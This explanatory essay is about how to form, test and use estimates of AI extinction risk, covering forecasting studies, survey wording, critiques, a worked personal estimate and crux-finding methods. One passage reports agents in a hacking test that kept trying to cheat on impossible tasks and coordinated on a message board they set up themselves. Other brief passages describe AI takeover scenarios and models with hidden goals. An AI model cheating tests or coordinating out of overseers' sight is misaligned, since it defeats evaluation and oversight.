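Someone who thinks the risk is practically zero would give ten quiet years a chance of almost 100%. Ten such years therefore shift the odds against the worried forecaster by a factor of 1/0.970 = 1.03, or about 3%. An observer who began at 50–50 between the two would now give the worried forecaster a 49.2% chance of being right. At this rate, it would take nearly a thousand quiet years to move from even odds to 20 to 1 against the worried forecaster.

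After those ten years, the worried forecaster should put the remaining risk by 2100 at 17.5%, because fewer years are left. Ten years without a catastrophe would count more heavily against someone who expects the entire 20% risk to fall within that decade, by 1.25 to 1.

### Forecasts of up to 25 years

The best evidence on long-range forecasting comes from questions that Philip Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues couldn't finish scoring the answers until 2022, and they reported the results in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024). Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes.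 They spent about a minute on each country. The researchers chose things that change slowly, to give long-range forecasters a fair chance.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Specialists were people who had worked or written on the subject.

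| Forecast | Share that happened | Base-rate rule | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

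The base-rate rule gives every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the event eventually happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so beating the rule is an achievement. Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the cases where a country did declare itself a nuclear power and 9% to the others, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialists did no better than anyone else. Everybody's errors grew with time, about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

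Some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. But only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, so the specialists' advantage depends heavily on those three countries. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they asked easy questions in a calm period of history.

A claim about extinction by 2100 is much harder to make well. It covers three times as many years, and there are no earlier cases to learn from, whereas the specialists could learn from earlier weapons programs. The study's answer scale also had steps of ten percentage points, so forecasters would have had to round both 0.12% and 4% to 0. The researchers extended their accuracy curves to a hundred years and found that the nuclear specialists should still beat someone who always says 50%. But each curve comes from only three time periods, and someone who says 50% about every rare event is easy to beat.

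In 1997, forecasters also answered a question closer to existential risk, estimating the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next 25 years, specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average of 11% and the others 18%. Nobody used one, which favored the specialists by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.89/0.82). If there had been a nuclear attack before 2007, the specialists would have been the worse forecasters. For the full century, the two groups gave 40% and 42%, so it hardly matters which group we trust over that period.

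A review for Open Philanthropy found that many past long-range forecasts were too imprecise to score. Others may be impossible to check because nobody kept reliable measurements of what they predicted.

### When the wording changes the answer

Scoring an estimate also assumes that the person has a definite one. In the tournament researchers' survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when the question came with a list of rare events and asked for odds in the form "1 in X" instead of a percentage. It isn't clear which change mattered more.

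Readers argued about this under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament. One pointed out that people usually hear odds for lotteries and percentages for elections, so the format alone suggests a range of sensible answers. To this reader, 0.1% sounded low and 1 in 1,000 sounded high. Another expected the list of examples to matter more, and suggested repeating the survey with more ordinary events on it. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, said the size of the drop had surprised the team.

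Experts' answers also depend on how a question is worded. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast gave even odds that by 2047 machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. For the full automation of every *occupation*, the date for even odds was 2116, although occupations are made up of tasks.

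In the same survey, some authors estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and their median was 5%. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, although the second event is only one way the first could happen.

A later survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), reports a far higher median of 70% among 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They had just heard a talk making the case for extinction risk, followed by a discussion between two sides. The question was about the result of "unimpeded AI development", which excludes the possibility that governments step in. The audience wasn't typical either, so the 70% doesn't show that opinion has changed since 2023.

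Researchers can misread their own questions too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked them to predict what percentage of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario fit best. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed the difference, and the institute corrected the report.

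The two questions can have very different answers. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expert should then predict that

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

of the panel will choose it. With the same assumptions, an expert who predicted 23% of the panel would see only a 4% chance of rapid progress. At least one superforecaster admitted to having answered the simpler question by mistake, so nobody knows quite what the 23% means. The institute had a sensible reason for its wording, which is that it can count the panel's votes in 2030, while people may still be arguing about which scenario came true. The mistake affected only one of 18 questions, but it was the one about the overall pace of AI.

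### The case against using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore all such estimates. They don't mind researchers or companies making them, but they think a government must justify limiting people's freedom, and that nobody can justify any particular figure for the risk from AI.

Insurers can justify their figures with records of past accidents. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't think any of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A good theory could make up for the lack of past cases. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but they have observed thousands of small ones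 and can work out how much rarer larger ones are. No one has an equivalent theory of technological progress and government.

That leaves forecasters asking people to trust their track records. But skill at predicting one kind of event doesn't imply skill at predicting another. We wouldn't believe someone who predicted that aliens would land within a year just because they were very good at predicting elections. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people can't tell from a track record whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. The first reports it, and the second does too but never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better under a common scoring rule.

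That number is so large partly because they have the two forecasters answer different questions, so chance differences between the questions outweigh the difference in skill. They also assume that true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so only one question in a hundred is about an event rare enough to matter. If both forecasters answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, including about 1,000 on such rare events. That is still far too many to be practical for existential risk, so their conclusion holds.

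Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that published estimates are probably too high is weaker. They raise the fair concern that people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. They also say that scoring rules encourage unsure forecasters to report the high end of their range. But someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% *should* say about 5%, because that is the overall probability. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. That is a political view, and it gives no reason to believe that the risk is low.

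Shendruk (2026) made a blunter version of the case in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, a week after Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave his estimate of more than 10%. Shendruk calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and says averaging many such figures only produces another baseless number. The article also changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which makes his claim considerably more extreme.

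Anyone alive to check past predictions of the end of the world would find that they had all failed, however great the danger had been. This limits what we can learn from Shendruk's observation that religions have made such predictions for thousands of years and have always been wrong. Shendruk's claim that expert guesses are no better than anyone else's is too strong. Tetlock's nuclear specialists did better than educated non-specialists, and the 2022 tournament's experts did better than the public on questions that have since resolved. Shendruk may be right that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as fraud using faked videos, but that has no bearing on how likely extinction is.

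### What the replies establish

People who defend these estimates often say that nobody can avoid them, because every decision assumes some probability. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 10,000 units and a policy would halve its probability. The policy is worth its cost if the risk is greater than

cost / (0.5 × 10,000).

A government that turns down a policy costing 100 units is therefore acting as if the risk is below 2%. Refusing to name a number doesn't free anyone from relying on one, though this doesn't show that anyone's number is accurate. The government doesn't need an exact number either, because it only has to know whether the risk is above or below 2%.

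The formula contains a second guess, that the policy would halve the risk. A reader pointed out in the comments on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which p(doom) doesn't measure. That change is especially hard to estimate for AI because companies already work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them, so it isn't clear what doing nothing would mean.

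A related reply is that every event is unique in some way. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) point out that whether an event counts as unique depends on how we define its reference class, and they describe ways to improve forecasts of one-off political events. This answers people who think a unique event can't have a probability at all. Narayanan and Kapoor don't hold that view; they object only that there is too little evidence about this particular event.

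*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that probabilities can be useful for policy even when the event is rare or unique. Probabilities also make forecasters accountable, because others can track who was right about AI progress. That is much harder when forecasts are given in words. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* describes how to score the forecasts that analysts publish, which starts with inferring the probabilities their words imply. Two people who agree that a catastrophe is "unlikely" could mean 30% and 0.01%, and might never find out that they disagree.

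Numbers still leave some vagueness. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, once described a p(doom) of 15% as optimistic, which baffled experts. Stating a disagreement precisely also doesn't make either side's figure better supported. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that a percentage makes a vague fear look like a measurement, and the replies about clarity don't address that worry.

A government can also work with a range. Taking the final medians of the 2023 skeptics and the concerned group, 0.12% and 20%, and the same assumptions as before, the results are:

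| Cost of the policy | Worth it if the risk is above | At 0.12% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | 2% | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 40% | No | No |

The two groups can agree on the cheap policy and the very expensive one without agreeing on the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor favor cheap policies that help even if the risk is negligible. But a range can't settle whether to adopt the policy that costs 100, and much of the argument is about policies like that. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development partly because they think these would probably *increase* existential risk. Another commenter noted that this is a confident claim about a risk they say nobody can estimate.

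The value people put on the future matters as much as the probability. If they think extinction is a million times worse than is assumed in the table, every policy in it is worth its cost at a probability of 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes even a tiny chance that God exists a sufficient reason to believe. They are right that this reasoning makes the probability almost irrelevant. That is an objection to how people use the estimates, and better estimates wouldn't fix it.

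### Partial tests

Even if nobody can score an estimate of extinction risk, we can check whether it is consistent with the same person's other beliefs. Someone who believes the risk is a constant 1% a year must accept a risk of 1 − 0.99⁷⁴, or 52%, by 2100. People often underestimate how risk accumulates. Tetlock's forecasters generally raised their estimates too little for longer periods, but the nuclear specialists came closest to the correct formula and were also the most accurate. This is weak evidence that more coherent forecasters also tend to be more accurate.

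When answers can't be checked against events or the rules of probability, *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) suggests checking whether people answer similar questions similarly and different questions differently. A person whose estimate changes a thousandfold when the question asks for odds instead of a percentage fails the first check. Someone who gives the same probability for the death of a tenth of humanity as for the death of everyone probably fails the second.

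Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise an estimate of exactly zero. Grilo (2024) found in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* that 7 of the 163 tournament participants who estimated extinction risk from AI by 2100 put it at exactly 0%. If they were rounding down, they should report the unrounded estimate.

Checking whether a person's estimates are consistent with each other can show that the set is flawed but not that it is accurate, because someone can be perfectly consistent whether they put the risk at 0.001% or 90%.

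Conditional forecasts are easier to compare with events. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both see an 18% chance that North Korea will have nuclear weapons in ten years. One gives the regime a 20% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The other puts these chances at 90% and 20%. The regime's collapse would have favored the first person's forecasts by 8 to 1, and its survival without a bomb would have favored the second's by 36 to 1. In fact it survived and tested a bomb in 2006, the one outcome to which both had given the same probability. Even then, each could see which part of their reasoning had failed, which the 18% alone would not have shown.

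People who split their estimates of AI risk into parts can learn from events in the same way. However, the 2023 participants sometimes reversed their conditional forecasts after more thought, so a failed forecast may show only that the person answered in a hurry.

Predictions of nearer events provide more evidence than years without a catastrophe do. In 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts said 81% or more, and another quarter said 30% or less. In November 2026, Understanding AI reported that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, had been found with Anthropic's Claude. That result favored the first group over the second by at least 2.7 to 1. Ten years without a catastrophe would shift the odds by only 1.03 to 1 between a skeptic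 and a forecaster who puts the risk at 20%. But the proof is evidence about the pace of AI, and the tournament's results so far show no link between short-range accuracy and beliefs about extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones but warn that a question clear enough to score may no longer be about anything important. For example, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that figure, but only because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams, which they thought revealed little about AI's effects on the world.

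*Are there superforecasts for existential risk* suggests asking what probability people will give, five years from now, to a nuclear war by 2100. Answers can be checked in five years, but only against people's opinions at that time, and everyone could still be wrong about the war. The tournament's method of rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts has the same limitation.

A person can also try to state the opposing case. Tetlock and colleagues make this a rule of adversarial collaboration and let the other side judge whether the account is good enough. Someone who can't state the opposing case probably hasn't considered all the evidence, and should be less confident in their estimate. Most of the skeptics and concerned participants in 2023 could state it fairly well, but the two groups' median estimates still differed by a factor of 167.

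## Working out an estimate of one's own

In the summer of 2026 Jacob Tsimerman won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. He then founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and asked Timothy Gowers, an earlier Fields medalist, to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers agreed, although he was no expert and was less alarmed than Tsimerman. Gowers did not know how worried he ought to be, so he decided to think harder about it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he described how far he had got.

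He had been putting the question off. He usually worried about climate change, and he knew he had thought far less about AI, even though many very intelligent people were afraid of it. Part of him didn't want to form an estimate, because a high one would oblige him to act. He wondered whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that risk. Years earlier he had avoided the philosopher Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for much the same reason, after hearing that nobody could read it and go on eating meat.

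People who already worry about AI are more likely to study it, which may push the field's estimates up. Gowers's account suggests a bias in the other direction, since people who dread having to act on a high estimate have a motive to avoid the subject.

Gowers thinks of arguments as coming in layers. The bottom layer is whatever occurs to people when they first consider a subject, the next is the standard replies, the one after that is the replies to those, and so on. He was disheartened to see people who deny climate change repeat bottom-layer arguments when a quick search would turn up the replies, and he realized that his own case against AI risk was no better. A bottom-layer argument can still be right, but someone who relies on one should have an answer to the usual reply.

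Gowers's main argument had been that AI can't want to kill us unless it has wants, which he doubted. He made this argument in January 2025, in a three-hour recorded conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky that was never released, but had given it up by October 2026. Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means* summarizes Gowers's newer position as three questions: whether AI has wants, whether it would then want to kill us, and whether it could. Gowers puts the chance that AI has wants at "basically 100%", meaning only that it shows "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", not that it feels anything.

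As evidence, Cheung points to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, named after a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of AI agents a test of hacking skills in which perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible by mistake. According to Cheung, agents with impossible tasks kept looking for a way to cheat. One worked out how to leave messages for the others and asked for help, and about 1,200 agents ended up on the resulting message board.

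The incident is good evidence that AI agents pursue aims with great persistence. But aiming to pass a test is very different from aiming to kill people, so someone can accept Gowers's answer to the first question and still have almost any view on the other two.

Gowers originally planned to base the essay on *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), which classifies ways that AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans. The paper sorts them into five classes by who intended to kill (nobody, a state, an institution, individuals or the AI itself) and illustrates each class with a story. In the story where nobody intends to kill, machines run the economy, solar panels earn more than crops, and people with no money or political power starve. In the story about states, countries program drone fleets to retaliate automatically,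 and small border violations escalate into a world war. In the story about institutions, a robotics company fighting governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its own staff.

These stories describe how AI could kill everyone, but they don't show that this is likely. They are more useful as a checklist for an estimate. Read literally, Gowers's three questions cover only the stories in which the AI itself wants people dead, so multiplying the three answers together would leave out the one in which people starve next to the solar panels.

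The essay became mostly a reaction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which a fellow mathematician gave Gowers at a conference dinner. He finished it within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected. He still calls himself far too uncertain to persuade anybody of a particular position. Readers following his example might also read an equally strong skeptic in the same week, because the last good book someone read tends to influence them more than it should.

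Nanda (2021) reported that *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* took about 70 hours of work and included feedback from more than 30 people. In the discussion of it, he explained that he had mostly been trying to absorb other researchers' inside views of their own specialties. In a later account of forming his own views, he questioned the common belief that an inside view is always better than relying on experts, and suggested combining the two. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, worked out her own estimate in a talk called *Will AI end everything?* Listeners most often said that the talk made them feel able to think about the question themselves instead of deferring.

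### One reader's estimate, step by step

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, joked that people frustrated by having to keep so many considerations in their heads can "just make up a number". The remedy is to write the considerations down next to the number. Suppose a reader, Rosa, has followed the arguments for some months but has never written anything down.

She begins by fixing the event and the date, asking whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by the end of 2100. She decides to count all five of Critch and Tsimerman's classes, including a virus that people design with AI's help. Then she adds futures in which most people survive but an AI or a dictator rules them permanently.

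Next she writes down an independent impression, 5%, along with the date and the two books that influenced her most. She tests it with a question that interviewees answered for *Big Picture AI Safety*: in a world that avoided catastrophe, what prevented it? If she can describe in detail how things go wrong but can't think of any way they go right, or the reverse, she needs to read more.

Then she splits the estimate by a crux. She chooses whether AI progress will be rapid, meaning that by 2030 AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. She gives this a 40% chance. She puts the risk at 8% if it happens and 1.5% if it doesn't, so her total is

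0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 1.5% = 3.2% + 0.9% = 4.1%.

This is a little below her first guess. She decides that the 5% came from picturing rapid progress too vividly, and keeps the 4.1%. To see which part deserves more study, she changes one number at a time:

| Change | New total |
|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress rises from 40% to 80% | 6.7% |
| Chance of rapid progress rises to 100% | 8.0% |
| Risk under rapid progress falls from 8% to 2% | 1.7% |
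| Risk under rapid progress doubles to 16% | 7.3% |
| Risk under rapid progress triples to 24% | 10.5% |

Doubling either number has nearly the same effect on Rosa's total. But the chance of rapid progress can't go above 100%, so nothing she learns about timelines alone can raise the total past 8%. Her estimate of the risk under rapid progress could be several times too high or too low, and well-informed people disagree about that risk by much more. She will also find out whether progress was rapid by waiting until 2030, so she should study AI's consequences before its timelines.

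She now compares each part with published estimates, but only to look for mistakes. If she moved toward other people's numbers at this stage, her impression would no longer be independent. The nearest figure to her 40% is the expert panel's 23%, which came from a question that some panelists misread. Using 23% instead would lower her total to 3.0%.

The panel's experts estimated the risk that a tenth of humanity would die, with medians of 10% under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress. The 2022 tournament experts' figures implied that roughly a quarter of such disasters would go on to kill almost everyone. Applying that fraction to the panel's medians gives 2.5% and 0.5%. Rosa's numbers are about three times as high. She finds that half of her 8% is for futures in which an AI takes permanent control but most people live, which the panel's question left out. The remaining 4% is not far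 from the panel's adjusted 2.5%.

Some researchers have published figures for much narrower parts of the risk. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an alignment researcher recalls a presentation from early 2024 that listed three reasons why AI might acquire the wrong goals. One was that scaling up a model's initial training would be enough to cause this, and the researcher gave that a 5% to 10% chance of being a catastrophic problem. Rosa can't just add up figures like these, because two causes might operate in the same system and people might notice the problem in time.

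After that she names observations that would change her estimate, with numbers attached, so that she can't reinterpret them later:

| Observation by the end of 2028 | Rosa's chance of it | Total if it happens | Total if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 50% | 6.05% | 2.15% |
| A developer finds that a model in wide use has pursued a hidden goal for months | 20% | 8.9% | 2.9% |

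The research result would raise her chance of rapid progress to 70%, and its absence would lower it to 10%. The hidden goal would raise her estimate of the risk under rapid progress to 20%, and its absence would lower it to 5%. The two overall risk estimates in each row, weighted by her chances of seeing and not seeing the observation, average to her original 4.1%, as they must.

Rosa also states a range. She could reasonably have said anything from 20% to 60% for rapid progress, from 2% to 25% for the risk if it happens, and from 0.5% to 4% for the risk if it doesn't. Combining the low answers gives 0.8%, and combining the high ones gives 16.6%. She is unlikely to have erred in the same direction every time, so she writes "1% to 15%". The range describes how much her estimate might change with more study. If she had to act today, she would still need a single number.

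All of this assumes that her way of splitting the question is a sensible one. Suppose she sees a 20% chance that it isn't, perhaps because what matters is who controls AI and not how quickly it improves. She then has to guess the risk in that case. If she says 10%, her total becomes

0.8 × 4.1% + 0.2 × 10% = 5.3%.

If Rosa uses a fallback of 1% instead, her estimate becomes 3.5%. Allowing for a faulty model pulls an estimate toward the fallback, so it can lower the estimate as well as raise it, and it has the largest effect on extreme numbers. With the same 20% allowance and a 10% fallback, a model's estimate of 0.01% becomes about 2%, which is 200 times as high, and an estimate of 90% becomes 74%. Rosa uses 10% because she finds it easier to imagine missed dangers than missed protections, though that may only reflect what she has been reading.

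After reaching her own estimate of 5.3%, she takes other people's estimates into account. She gives equal weight to her figure and the two final medians from the 2023 project, 0.12% for the skeptics and 20% for the concerned group. Equal weighting is generous to her own view, and the project defined catastrophe more narrowly than she does. The arithmetic mean is 8.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 2.5%. She thinks one of the three views is roughly right but can't tell which, so she uses the arithmetic mean and writes "5.3% on my own reading, 8.5% after giving weight to others".

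### Finding cruxes with another person

Someone working alone can easily miss a question that matters to everyone else. Double crux is a way of finding such questions in conversation. The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, developed it for its courses, and Duncan Sabien wrote it up in 2017. Two people who disagree each list the questions whose answers could change their mind, then look for one that is on both lists and that they would answer differently. They make that question as concrete as they can and discuss it instead of the original one. If they get stuck, they repeat the process with the new question.

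Suppose Rosa's friend Tom puts the risk under rapid progress at 40%, compared with her 8%. Both of their lists include whether governments would shut down dangerous AI systems after a first serious disaster. Both think the risk would be 4% if governments would do so and 44% if they wouldn't. Rosa is 90% sure that they would, and Tom is 90% sure that they wouldn't:

Rosa: 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 44% = 8%

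Tom: 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 44% = 40%

The two turn out to agree about AI but disagree about governments. They could now read about how quickly governments acted after past industrial disasters, which neither had thought of doing.

Real disagreements are rarely this neat, and even the best crux in the 2023 project would have narrowed the gap between a typical pair's estimates by only about a twentieth.

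Double crux also requires people to tell an opponent what would prove them wrong, which few would do in front of an audience. In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker answered with an open letter saying that in-person debates seemed confrontational and not truth-seeking. Alexander (2026) agreed in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Letters give both writers time to think, but each can still choose which of the other's points to answer.

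### Asking a language model for the cruxes

A person with no willing opponent might ask a chatbot instead. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can predict what its own forecasts will depend on. They had models make nine separate forecasts for each of 59 games in an American college basketball tournament, and about thirty for each of 15 events from Metaculus. They then compared the forecasts in pairs and extracted the factual questions on which each pair disagreed. A question counted as a crux if a different answer could have changed the conclusion. Separately, they asked a model to predict the cruxes without seeing any of the forecasts.

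For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive. The forecasts actually differed on, among other things, whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

To compare the predicted cruxes with the actual ones, Reber and colleagues grouped questions that meant the same thing and counted how many groups contained both kinds. They then shuffled the labels at random and counted again:

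| | Basketball games | Metaculus events |
|---|---|---|
| Groups containing both predicted and actual cruxes | 13.4% | 39.9% |
| The same after shuffling the labels | 39.2% | 70.9% |

Scores below the shuffled figure mean that the model's predictions were mostly about things other than the questions that divided its forecasts. They don't mean that the model would have done better by guessing, because shuffling puts some of the actual cruxes on both lists. The shuffled figure therefore shows how much the lists would overlap if they came from the same source. Asking for more specific predictions narrowed the difference from that figure by about a third. Extracting cruxes from one finished forecast came much closer to it, but for the basketball games this found less than a third of the cruxes that came from comparing all nine forecasts.

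The forecasts came mostly from small, cheap models, so stronger ones might do better. For the Metaculus events, the predicting model was given only the question, while the forecasting model could search the web. This difference can't explain the basketball result, because there both models worked from the same scouting reports. A bigger limitation is that every crux counted equally, so a model that missed ten trivial questions but found the decisive one would have scored badly.

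*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each crux mattered. It had eight models propose a crux for each of 293 questions on a prediction market, where people bet on real events, and recorded how far the market's estimate moved when the answer to the crux became known. Proposals that no one could resolve scored zero. A vague crux such as "Will the U.S. economy show signs of weakness?" fails because nobody can say when it has been answered. The best model averaged 0.016 bits of information, compared with 0.007 for moments picked at random. For a market at 50%, those scores correspond to moves of about 7.5 and 5 percentage points. Better models proposed better cruxes, but even the best were only slightly more informative than the random moments.

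So Rosa can use a chatbot's list to jog her memory, but she shouldn't assume that it contains the questions her estimate depends on. She could instead copy the method that worked, by writing out her reasoning from scratch on several days and checking which assumptions had changed. Nobody seems to have tested this on people, but forecasters in the 2023 project sometimes changed their answers when they had more time, so she would probably find that some of her assumptions had changed too.

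### When 1% and 10% lead to the same choice

People can agree about the size of a risk and still disagree about what to do. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) complains that when other philosophers dismiss AI risk, he usually can't tell whether they think it is negligible or think people should ignore it anyway. He thinks even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive calls for research and precautions. This condition is easier to meet than a 1% chance of extinction, because humanity might well survive such a technology. One commenter on the piece objected that present language models are not leading toward AGI, which disputes whether the chance is as high as 1%, not whether a 1% chance would justify acting.

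For many personal choices, the exact figure hardly matters. *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026) is a column about whether to invest in a pension. According to its summary, humanity would still have almost a 90% chance of being here. Suppose savings grow by 4% a year after inflation for thirty years. A 10% chance that nobody will be left to spend them lowers the expected payout by as much as cutting the return to about 3.6%. A 1% chance is equivalent to a return of 3.97%. Hardly anyone would stop saving over the difference between those two returns. At 50%, the equivalent return is 1.6%, and some people might stop. Gowers's decision to join an advisory panel was similar. He had little to lose by giving advice, so he could sensibly agree before he had any number.

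Gowers also argues that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. This is correct if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, whatever the initial risk. If it means a thousandth of the existing risk, they would save about 820,000 lives in expectation when the risk is 10%, and 82,000 when it is 1%.

The difference between 1% and 10% starts to matter when the alternative is also valuable. Suppose Rosa can take a job in AI safety that would remove a millionth of the risk, or a job at a health charity that would save 300 lives. Suppose also that any catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive now, and that she counts only those deaths. The safety job would then save 82 lives in expectation if the risk is 1% and 820 if it is 10%. She should choose it if the risk is above about 3.7%, and the charity if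 it is below. She would choose the safety job using her own estimate of 5.3% or the arithmetic mean of 8.5%, but the charity using the geometric mean of 2.5%.

The guess that the safety job would remove a millionth of the risk is even rougher than the estimate of the risk itself. If the job would remove only a ten-millionth, the charity is the better choice even at a 10% risk, and if it would remove a hundred-thousandth, the job is better even at 1%. Rosa should find out what people in that job have achieved before she spends another month deciding between 5.3% and 8.5%.
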